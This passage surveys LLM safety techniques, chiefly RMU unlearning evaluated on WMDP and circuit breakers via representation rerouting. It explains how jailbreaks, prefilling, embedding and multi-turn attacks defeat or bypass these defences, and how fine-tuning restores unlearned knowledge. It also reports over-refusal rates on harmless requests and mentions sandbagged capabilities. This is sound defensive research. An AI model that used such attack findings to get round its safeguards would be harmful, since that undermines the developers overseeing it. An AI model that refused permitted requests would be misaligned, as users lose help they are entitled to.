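Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge from a model by training on a limited sample of texts. They reasoned that a model's activations encode its knowledge of the world, so they defined the loss on activations. RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, which leaves little usable information for the later layers.

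### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. The biology questions cover topics such as viral genetics, enhanced pathogens and the history of bioweapons, while the cybersecurity questions are mostly about finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

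The questions are a proxy because experts removed any they considered too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

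A multiple-choice score still can't show whether a model could guide someone through a long project, or whether it understands a fact or has only memorized it. Some questions may also be easy to guess from the length of the options. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined the cybersecurity questions on which an attack on an unlearned model raised its accuracy. The correct option was the longest in 52 percent of them, compared with 14 percent of the other cybersecurity questions.

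### How RMU works

Like DPO, RMU compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy. The forget set for biology contains the research papers the WMDP questions are based on, and the one for cybersecurity contains passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The WMDP questions are not in the training data. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The researcher chooses a layer ℓ and draws a random vector u, which has length 1 and stays fixed throughout training. Multiplying u by a scale c gives the target for every token of hazardous text. If h(t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ for token t, the loss is:

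L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h_frozen(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The forget term is the squared distance between the activations and the target. Unlike the gradient ascent objective, it has a minimum, which it reaches when every hazardous token has the activation vector c·u. The later layers then receive the same vector whatever the text is about. The retain term is the squared distance from the frozen model's activations on the same harmless text, and α sets its weight.

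Training updates only the MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. This saves memory because neither the loss nor its gradient involves any layer above ℓ. RMU alternates between updates on the biology and cybersecurity forget sets to remove knowledge of both.

Independent draws of u point in similar directions because Li and colleagues draw each entry uniformly from between 0 and 1, so none is negative. The average product of two such entries is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3. With thousands of entries, two independently drawn vectors therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, whereas the similarity would be near 0 if the entries had random signs.

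A small example shows how the two terms interact. Suppose layer ℓ computes two activations as h = Wx, where x is the vector from the layer below and training can change only W. A hazardous token has activations (0.6, 0.8) and a harmless token has (0.8, −0.6). With u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 5, the target is (4, 3), so the forget term starts at 3.4² + 2.2² = 16.4.

The incoming vectors of the two tokens have length 1 and an inner product of 0.6, so a step on the forget term also moves the harmless token's activations 60 percent as far as the other token's. With α = 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows.

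| Step | Hazardous token | Harmless token | Forget term | Retain term (before weighting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.80, −0.60) | 16.40 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.28, 1.24) | (1.21, −0.34) | 10.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (1.63, 1.47) | (1.21, −0.34) | 7.98 | 0.24 |
| 10 | (3.12, 2.43) | (0.96, −0.50) | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| 50 | (3.99, 3.00) | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The retain term has no effect on the first step because the model is still identical to its frozen copy. On the second step, it exactly cancels the forget term's pull on the harmless token's activation vector, and after that the vector moves back toward its original value. By step 50, it has returned to that value, and the hazardous token's activation vector is five times its original length.

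Both terms can reach zero only because the layer receives different vectors for the two tokens. If it received the same vector, it would have to produce the same activations for both. The best compromise would then lie 1/(1 + α) of the way to the target, or a fifth in this example. With the α of 1,200 that Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, the activations would hardly move.

### Scores before and after RMU

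Li and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and conversation quality with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies from 1 to 10.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
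| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | – |

The WMDP scores fell most of the way to chance. In 95 out of 100 attempts, a model that guessed every answer would score about 22.6 to 27.4 percent on the biology questions and 23.1 to 26.9 percent on the cybersecurity questions. All six scores are above these ranges. The models may have kept some of the knowledge, or they may be using clues such as the length of the options.

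The other methods Li and colleagues tested did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, lowered the biology score only to 59.5 percent, yet MMLU fell to 44.7 percent and MT-Bench to 1.00. SCRUB, which pushes the model's output probabilities on the forget set away from the original model's, lowered the biology score to 43.8 percent and MT-Bench to 1.43. RMU therefore beat older output-level losses, but the comparison did not include NPO, so it does not show that RMU beats the best output-level losses.

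Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. On the unlearned models, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer.

They then tried GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt so that the model answers it. GCG broke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps on each of two hazardous prompts, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model still produced gibberish. Dang, Pham and colleagues explain why in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024). GCG uses gradients to decide which tokens to replace. If the activations stay close to c·u whatever the prompt is, replacing a token changes almost nothing, so the gradient can't guide the attack.

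A model that resists this kind of search may still have the knowledge. Li and colleagues themselves found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the WMDP score.

### Why the scale and the layer matter

RMU grew out of CUT, a method in the first release of WMDP, which is described in the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. CUT moved activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's activations. Li and colleagues then found that CUT worked because it lengthened the activation vectors, and that the direction didn't matter. They dropped the novice direction because random vectors of the same length worked just as well.

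The right length, c, varies greatly between models. Li and colleagues set it to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and to 300 for the larger Mixtral and Yi models. They applied the loss at layer 7 in Zephyr and Mixtral and at layer 15 in Yi. *REVS* (2024) adapted RMU to remove single pieces of personal data, such as email addresses, from two other models. Its tuned values of c ranged from 0.161 to 1,000.

Dang and colleagues found that in Zephyr-7B, a larger c brought activations on hazardous text closer to the direction of u and lowered the WMDP scores faster, but also lowered the MMLU score. After RMU, the highest logit at each of the first 30 tokens of the model's answers to WMDP questions was lower and varied less, which means the model was less confident in the tokens it wrote. This fits their theoretical argument that the later layers, given a nearly constant vector, produce logits that depend little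 on the question.

Next, they kept c at 6.5 and applied the loss at different layers. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activation vectors for hazardous text were shorter than 6.5 and grew towards the target during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and their length didn't change. The formula alone doesn't explain why they didn't shrink, because the squared distance also penalizes vectors that are too long.

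Adaptive RMU replaces c with β times the length of the frozen model's activation vector for the same text. With β = 5, a vector of length 2 gets a target of length 10. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, this lowered the biology score to 23.7 percent and the cybersecurity score to 26.5 percent, both within the range expected from guessing. In the same experiments, ordinary RMU lowered each score to 28.8 percent. MMLU was 55.0 percent with Adaptive RMU and 56.8 percent with RMU.

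Adaptive RMU makes more layers usable, but the choice of layer still matters, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict.

| Model | Layer | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | Before unlearning | 64.8 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| | 7 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 56.5 |
| | 8 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 59.9 |
| | 9 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before unlearning | 71.2 | 43.9 | 62.0 |
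| | 7 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 60.0 |
| | 10 | 65.1 | 32.5 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Before unlearning | 67.3 | 44.1 | 58.7 |
| | 7 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 55.7 |
| | 11 | 27.6 | 25.7 | 35.1 |

In Yi-6B, unlearning almost completely failed at layer 8 but worked at the layers on either side. In Mistral-7B, unlearning at layer 11 gave good WMDP scores but ruined the model's general knowledge. A researcher therefore has to try several layers and test each resulting model on both WMDP and general knowledge.

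### Damage to harmless knowledge

Accuracy falls sharply in the MMLU subjects closest to the forget sets, but the overall score drops slightly because these are only a few of the 57 subjects.

| MMLU subject (accuracy, %) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
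| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Two of the three models scored no better than chance on virology, including introductory material that Li and colleagues had not meant to remove. The researchers acknowledge that RMU unlearns too much. When they used it to remove law from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the related subject of jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3 to 37.0 percent.

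RMU is also highly sensitive to individual terms. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the activations for all later tokens. A harmless question about the history of a vaccine could therefore get a useless answer if it mentions a virus from the forget set.

The design of the loss probably encourages this. Every token in a hazardous paper has the same target, including words like "the" and "results". Only the preceding text distinguishes such a word from the same word in a harmless document, and a rare technical term is an easy clue. Wikitext contains few of these terms, so the retain loss does little to correct the model's reliance on them.

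As an obvious remedy, the retain set can be drawn from harmless texts in the same field. Li and colleagues collected such texts but found that RMU worked better with Wikitext, because the closer material risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again. When Dang and colleagues used the field-specific sets with Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B, the biology score stayed near its original 63.7 percent for most choices of layer. It fell below 30 percent only at layers 6 and 10, where the MMLU score also fell to about 30 percent.

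They attribute the failure to overlap between the forget and retain sets, which share many words and phrases. This is close to the case in the small example where the layer receives the same vector for both tokens. The retain term then holds in place the same activations that the forget term is meant to move.

### Other targets for the activations

Many later methods keep RMU's basic structure but steer the activations toward different targets. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes three of these targets in a common notation.

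| Method | Target for activations on hazardous text |
|---|---|
| RMU | c·u, the same for every token |
| Adaptive RMU | β·‖h_frozen‖·u, longer where the original activations are longer |
| RSV | h_frozen + c·ε, the original activations plus a random vector ε |
| SRMU | A displacement along selected features, with random signs |
| ReVa | A vector associated with refusing to answer |

RSV (random steering vector) draws ε from a normal distribution, so its entries can be negative. RSV's target also includes the original activations, which RMU is meant to replace entirely.

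SRMU is an attempt to make RMU more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU displaces all features of the activations regardless of what they represent. SRMU instead maps how important each feature is for the hazardous text and uses that map to scale the displacement. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou similarly criticize RMU for giving no guidance on which representations to change.

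The direction of the target may matter more than the WMDP scores suggest. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that the choice of target vector affects the unlearned model's behavior and capabilities. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that any direction works, because they measured how much knowledge the model lost, not what it did instead. The paper also describes ReVa, which uses a refusal vector to make the unlearned model more honest; a model that declines to answer is easier to interpret than one that produces gibberish.

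*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) modifies the activations in the loss rather than the target. It removes their main directions of variation before measuring their distance from the target, on the grounds that changes along those directions are easy to reverse.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, achieves lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores. It tested UUE on Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, both small models from 2023. Zephyr-7B remains popular partly because researchers can compare their results with Li and colleagues' published scores. Progress on Zephyr-7B is weak evidence of how these methods would work on a frontier model.

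### Reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that RMU and NPO leave sensitive content in these steps and often make the model worse at reasoning. A test like WMDP, which checks only whether the model picks the right option, would miss this content. Suppressing the reasoning with special tokens didn't solve the problem either.

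The proposed replacement, R²MU, applies representation misdirection to the reasoning steps as well. To protect general reasoning, it also trains the model on worked examples like those developers use to teach reasoning to smaller models. To support R²MU, a service would therefore have to combine a loss on activations with ordinary supervised training.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. RMU substantially lowered the WMDP scores of one such model, Mixtral-8x7B, although Mixtral kept more of its biology score than the other two models.

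*SEUF* (2024) found much worse results in a pilot study of unlearning on a DeepSeek model. The score on the forget task fell from 0.38 to about 0.25, but utility also fell, from 0.55 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Results were similar whether training updated the routers, the experts or both. SEUF's own method updates only the expert most strongly associated with the forget set, together with its router.

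One possible explanation, from *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), is that hazardous and harmless texts go to different experts, so the retain term rarely reaches the experts that the forget term changes most. Suppose one expert processes 40 percent of the hazardous tokens but only 2 percent of the Wikitext tokens. The forget term then acts on it 20 times as often as the retain term. A larger α would also increase the penalty on experts that don't need it.

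The method in that work, TRACE, selects the experts that matter most for the forget set and gives more weight to the retain tokens that are routed to them. In the example, those tokens would need about 20 times their normal weight. TRACE needs a record of which expert processed each token, in addition to the activations that RMU uses.

### What a service would have to expose

RMU requires several things that the closed fine-tuning services described earlier don't offer. It doesn't use token probabilities, though, and the researcher doesn't need to download the model's weights.

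| Part of RMU | What the service must provide |
|---|---|
| Target layer | A choice of layer, and its activation vector for every token |
| Forget term | A loss on those vectors, with gradients that flow back into the weights |
| Retain term | The frozen model's activations at the same layer, for the same retain-set tokens |
| Local update | A choice of which layers and which of their matrices to train |
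| Training loop | Separate forget and retain sets, values for c and α, and control over the number and order of steps |

Training with RMU requires read access to activations and a way to pass gradients back into the model. The activations must be separate for each token, not pooled into one vector for the whole text, because RMU's loss compares each token's activation with its target. Li and colleagues updated the MLP weights directly, but LoRA could probably be used instead.

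If the loss ran on the customer's own computer, the service would have to send activations out and receive gradients back. Dang and colleagues used batches of four texts with up to 512 tokens each for biology. Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so one batch is about 17 megabytes at two bytes per number. Each step would transfer three batches of activations (forget, retain and frozen retain) and two batches of gradients, about 84 megabytes in total. Over 500 steps, that would be about 42 gigabytes, and a larger model would need more.

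A provider could avoid these transfers by offering RMU as a built-in method. The customer would upload two sets of texts and choose the layer, c, α and the number of steps, and no activations would leave the provider's machines. The customer could run standard RMU this way, but could not test a new target or a different distance measure.

Either version would have to allow many short runs. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tuned the target layer, the layers to update, the subset of weights and the scale independently. Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last and tried 150, 300 and 500 training steps. For a 32-layer model, trying every combination of just these two settings would take about 90 runs.

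*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) achieves some of the same effect without training by redirecting activations while the model runs, which leaves its weights unchanged. This lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, while MMLU fell only from 58.90 to 58.05 percent. The service would not need to compute gradients, but it would have to let the customer change a layer's activations whenever the model processes a prompt.

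## Circuit breakers and representation rerouting, from 2024

RMU disrupts a model's activations whenever a hazardous subject comes up, even in a harmless question. A developer may instead want a model that can discuss the subject but won't give harmful answers. The usual method is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. People get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

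*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing the activations a model produces while writing a harmful answer, so that it can't finish the answer. The paper calls this circuit breaking, and its main technique is representation rerouting (RR).

Developers can train a model against known jailbreaks, but they can't list every prompt that might work. Zou and colleagues argued that targeting harmful answers is easier, because the activations that produce them don't depend on the jailbreak used. If that is right, disrupting those activations also defends against unseen jailbreaks. A circuit breaker can also interrupt the model at any token, so a jailbreak has to keep working for the whole answer.

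### How the rerouting loss works

RR uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that has no safety training. They removed examples that closely resembled their test questions. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful.

Models that already refuse well, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, need two adjustments. Zou and colleagues added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing. They also removed the request from some harmful examples, leaving only the answer, so that training would act on the activations that produce the answer rather than those that produce a refusal.

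As before, h is an activation vector in the model being trained and h_frozen is the vector for the same token in the frozen copy. At training step s out of T, the loss is:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h_frozen)) on the circuit-breaker set, where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

L_retain = ‖h − h_frozen‖ on the retain set

L = α·(1 − s/2T)·L_reroute + α·(s/2T)·L_retain

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. RR pushes the new activations until they are perpendicular to the old ones, so that they have no component in the direction that led to the harmful answer.

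Suppose the frozen vector for a token in a harmful answer is (0.6, 0.8) and the new vector has moved to (0.96, 0.28). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.8. If training could move the activations directly, with a learning rate of 1 and no retain term, the updates would go as follows.

| Step | New vector | Cosine with frozen vector | Rerouting loss | Length of new vector |
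|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1.13, −0.30) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.17 |
| 2 | (0.93, −1.06) | −0.21 | 0 | 1.41 |

After the second step the cosine is negative, so the loss and its gradient are zero and the vector stops moving. Without this cut-off, training would continue towards a cosine of −1, where the new vector is the old one with its sign reversed. Later layers could learn to use that reversed vector just as easily.

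The vector also gets longer at every step, even though the loss doesn't depend on its length. The gradient of a cosine is always at right angles to the vector, and a step in that direction lengthens it. This may help explain why Zou and colleagues saw the activations of their RR models grow dramatically on harmful text.

The example starts at a cosine of 0.8 because the gradient is zero at a cosine of 1, the maximum. Real training starts at that point, since the two vectors are identical at first. In exact arithmetic, training would never change the model, but in practice tiny rounding differences are probably enough to start it off.

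RMU needs a target of the right length, but RR works with any perpendicular direction. There are many of these, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries centred on zero typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps. The weight on rerouting falls from almost 10 to 5, while the weight on the retain term rises from almost 0 to 5. The retain term never gets the larger weight, but it alone affects training on any batch where the cosines have fallen to zero or below. Unlike RMU's retain term, it uses an unsquared distance, so its gradient with respect to the activations doesn't shrink as they get closer to their original values.

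The rerouting loss applied at layers 10 and 20, and training updated LoRA weights in every layer from 0 to 20. The settings for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 were the same except that α was 5. Each model took 20 minutes to train on a single A100 GPU.

RR would need about the same access to activations and gradients from a fine-tuning service as RMU does. It fits existing services better in one respect, because it already uses LoRA, but the provider would also have to accept a training file full of harmful answers.

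### Results on text

Zou and colleagues tested both models with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests the model complied with, as judged by a classifier and checked by hand. R2D2 is a version of Mistral-7B trained to resist GCG, the automated search for harmful prompts that also failed against RMU. PAIR uses a second language model to write jailbreaks. The prefilling test begins the model's answer with words of agreement. The embedding test alters the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires direct access to the model.

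| Test | Mistral-7B, before → after RR | R2D2 | Llama-3-8B, before → after RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (%) | 57.8 → 4.9 | 16.5 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| GCG (%) | 88.7 → 11.2 | 7.8 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| PAIR (%) | 69.5 → 23.3 | 59.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Prefilling (%) | 95.0 → 4.9 | 46.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
| Embedding (%) | 92.1 → 15.7 | 46.3 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
| Average of all ten tests (%) | 76.7 → 9.8 | 31.7 | 38.1 → 3.8 |
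| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.60 → 7.53 | 6.00 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks (%) | 65.4 → 65.4 | 61.2 | 68.8 → 68.3 |

The prefilling results are the best support for the idea behind RR. Before RR, Llama-3 refused most direct requests but usually continued an answer that had already been started. RR made it stop partway through. R2D2 did better than RR on the attack R2D2 was trained against, but much worse on PAIR and prefilling.

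Some losses are not visible in the capability averages. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, Mistral's score fell from 84.8 to 82.6 percent and Llama-3's from 78.6 to 76.8 percent.

RR also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 such requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Llama-3's refusal rate nearly tripled, from 2.2 to 6.2 percent, and Mistral's rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent. Both models still refused less often than R2D2, at 10.6 percent, and Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from Anthropic, at 20.6 percent.

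A user who triggers a circuit breaker by mistake may get meaningless text instead of a polite refusal. Zou and colleagues found in their examples that the model's activations changed sharply from layer 10 onwards, often before it had written anything of its own. They suggest that a developer could detect this change, stop the model and show the user a clear message.

### Which parts of the method matter

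Zou and colleagues also tried other losses on the same data and averaged attack success over six attacks. On Mistral, RMU's loss reduced attack success to 2.8 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for RR, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for RR. On Llama-3, training with RMU's loss didn't converge. Better tuning might have fixed this, since the right scale for RMU varies so much between models. RR therefore doesn't always block more attacks than RMU's loss, and its main advantage is that it needs less tuning and does less damage.

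The training data also made a large difference. On Llama-3, attack success was 2.5 percent with the full method. Leaving out the training answers whose requests had been removed raised it to 5.8 percent. When the retain set had no refusals, attack success fell to 0.6 percent, but the model also became less capable.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted requests from its own category well. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities generalized better to the other categories than training on cybercrime did. RR needs examples of the kinds of harm it should prevent, though it may not need examples of every jailbreak.

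A simpler alternative leaves the model unchanged. Zou and colleagues trained probes to recognize harmful activations and stop the answer. They set the probes to interrupt about as many harmless requests as RR did.

| Average attack success over five tests (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3 | 6.8 |
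| RR | 11.2 | 3.1 |

The better probe performed almost as well as RR on Mistral, and a service could support it by providing read access to activations, without custom training. But the comparison probably makes the probes look better than they are, because none of the attacks tried to evade them.

### Images, agents and Cygnet

For models that accept images, Zou and colleagues applied RR to the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and left the image encoder unchanged. They tested it on 133 harmful image-text pairs. To test agents, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 harmful requests that it could carry out by calling functions, such as one that sends an email. They compared RR with a safety prompt, an instruction to avoid harmful responses.

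| Share of harmful requests carried out (%) | Original | Safety prompt | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, no attack | 77.4 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Images altered to make the model comply | 91.0 | 96.2 | 14.3 |
| Agent, direct request | 58 | 29 | 8 |
| Agent, forced to begin a function call | 82 | 78 | 14 |

The safety prompt was almost useless under attack, though it helped otherwise. RR worked with or without an attack, and the models did about as well as before on tests of image understanding and function calling. The agent still carried out 14 of the 100 requests in the hardest test, which is a high rate for a system that can act without a person checking each step.

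Cygnet is another version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. It had an attack success rate of zero on nine of the ten text tests and 7.9 percent on the embedding test, for an average of 0.8 percent. It scored 8.21 on MT-Bench and averaged 71.9 percent on the six benchmarks, both higher than the original Llama-3.

Zou and colleagues describe the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, but the fall from 38.1 to 0.8 percent is a factor of about 48. They didn't test Cygnet's other methods separately, so it is unclear how much circuit breakers contributed to its results or why its capabilities improved.

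### Independent tests

Zou and colleagues included the embedding test to approximate the worst case. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated it with a stronger attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Their attack succeeded on 100 percent of requests against both RR models, compared with 15.7 percent for Mistral and 9.6 percent for Llama-3 in the original test.

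Part of the difference arises because they generated 20 answers per request, which gave each attack many more chances to succeed. Without the repeated answers, the success rates were 57.2 and 51.7 percent. These are still several times the original figures, so the first test was too weak.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't specific to RR. Schwinn and Geisler had expected this result, because experience in other fields suggests that an attack with no limit on how it changes the input should always succeed. They consider the attack unrealistic for closed models, whose users can send only ordinary text or images. For an open-weight model, however, RR offers little protection against someone with the skill to run the attack.

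Zou and colleagues had released their code and trained models, including *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*, which made independent testing much easier. Schwinn and Geisler also thank them for helping with the re-evaluation.

Attacks spread over longer conversations are a more serious problem for closed models, because they need no access to the model's weights. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-request conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft tested the Llama-3 RR model with conversations that approach a harmful goal gradually. The attacks succeeded 54.2 percent of the time, only slightly less often than against the original Llama-3.

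The figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.8 percent average in the earlier tests, because the harmful goals were different. A language model scored the conversations and sometimes misjudged them, so Bullwinkel and colleagues produced five successful conversations by hand and checked them. They also cite Li and others (2024), in which people got past circuit breakers with conversations they wrote themselves.

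To find out why the circuit breakers failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish activations on RR's harmful examples from those on its harmless ones. It was 99.9 percent accurate on new single-request examples. They then applied it to the final, harmful answers in the five conversations. The classifier usually labelled far fewer of an answer's tokens as harmful when the model had also processed an earlier exchange. With the full conversation, the activations were closer to those for harmless text.

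Each answer was worded the same, and only the preceding text changed. This undermines the assumption that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on how the model arrived at it. Putting the whole conversation in a single prompt gave nearly the same result, so the content of the earlier text mattered more than the number of turns. A circuit-breaker training set of short requests and answers doesn't prepare a model for this, and adding longer conversations is an obvious remedy to try.

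RR also appears to block an ability without erasing it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that show a skill only when given a password, and found that switching off the weights added by RR returned the models to their earlier state.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later methods try to fix RR's weakness in long conversations, its excess refusals or its lack of a useful target. *X-Boundary* (2025) addresses the first two by explicitly training the model to separate activations on harmful text from those on harmless text that resembles it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, X-Boundary and circuit breakers tied for the lowest attack success rate on one multi-turn attack, but X-Boundary's average rate of excess refusals was 20.05 percent lower. Circuit breakers can therefore resist some multi-turn attacks, but with more refusals of harmless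 requests.

Pushing the two kinds of activations further apart isn't always better. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing and diagnosing model safety, found an extremely large separation in Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and linked it to poor judgement of borderline requests. The model had no circuit breakers, so the finding is only a reason to check for the same problem in models trained with RR or X-Boundary.

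Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced RR's loss with one made of four terms. If d is the difference between a text's new and original activations, the loss is:

L = ½·‖d_safe‖ − α·‖d_unsafe‖ − β·S + γ·KL

The first term keeps activations on safe text close to their original values, and the second pushes activations on unsafe text away from theirs. S is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations on different unsafe prompts. Raising S draws these activations towards a single direction, which should lead to consistent refusals instead of random text. Zou and colleagues had left steering towards refusal to future work. The last term is a KL penalty on safe text.

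The second term in RepBend's loss has no minimum, like the loss for gradient ascent. RR avoids this problem by stopping at a cosine of zero, while RepBend relies on a fixed number of training steps and its other loss terms to limit the damage. RepBend also requires a service to provide more than RR does, because it needs both activations and full next-token probabilities.

Yousefpour and colleagues report that RepBend reduces attack success by up to 95 percent and outperforms circuit breakers, RMU and NPO. They tested it on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B against five attacks that use only the model's normal interface and three that need access to its internals. RepBend had the best overall results against the three attacks that need internal access, and they describe its performance against the other five as reasonable. It worked best from layer 20 onwards, whereas ordinary RMU failed in the later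 layers of Zephyr-7B.

Training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training. *SAFEPATH* (2025) addresses harmful reasoning and compares its method with circuit breakers. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) criticizes circuit breakers for depending heavily on datasets prepared in advance. Its method looks for safety features remaining in the weakened model by pruning the parts most active in abilities such as reasoning. Training then moves the model's activations towards those features. The loss target therefore comes from the model itself, but the method can only restore safety behaviour that the model still has in some form.

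### Use in deployed models

At least one company has sold access to a model with circuit breakers. Gray Swan, an AI security company where Zou and several colleagues worked on the method, offered Cygnet through a free chat page and a paid API, and let companies run it on their own machines. In *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*, Gray Swan acknowledges that no model, including Cygnet, can guarantee absolute safety.

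The company's later marketing is less cautious. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* calls circuit breakers the first adversarially robust alignment technique, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Schwinn and Geisler or Bullwinkel and colleagues. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists two security products, Shade and Cygnal, but not Cygnet. Shade tests models with automated attacks. Gray Swan says Cygnal filters a model's inputs and outputs, monitors its use, and works with any model without retraining.

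xAI, which makes Grok, is a frontier model developer that has publicly considered circuit breakers. In a draft risk management framework from February, xAI (2025) listed them among the safeguards it might use and cited Zou and colleagues' paper. The version that xAI (2025) issued in August lists safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters instead. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June 2026 also lists training, system prompts and filters, and doesn't mention circuit breakers. None of the three documents reports that a deployed Grok model used them, but the later lists don't rule it out, because xAI describes its safeguards as drawing on a broad variety of techniques.

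## KL penalties and other limits on drift, 2024–2026

RMU and representation rerouting both have a retain term that keeps a model's activations close to those of a frozen copy. A KL penalty does the same for output probabilities. Regularized fine-tuning adds the penalty to the loss for a new task, L = L_task + λ·KL, where λ sets how strongly drift is penalized.

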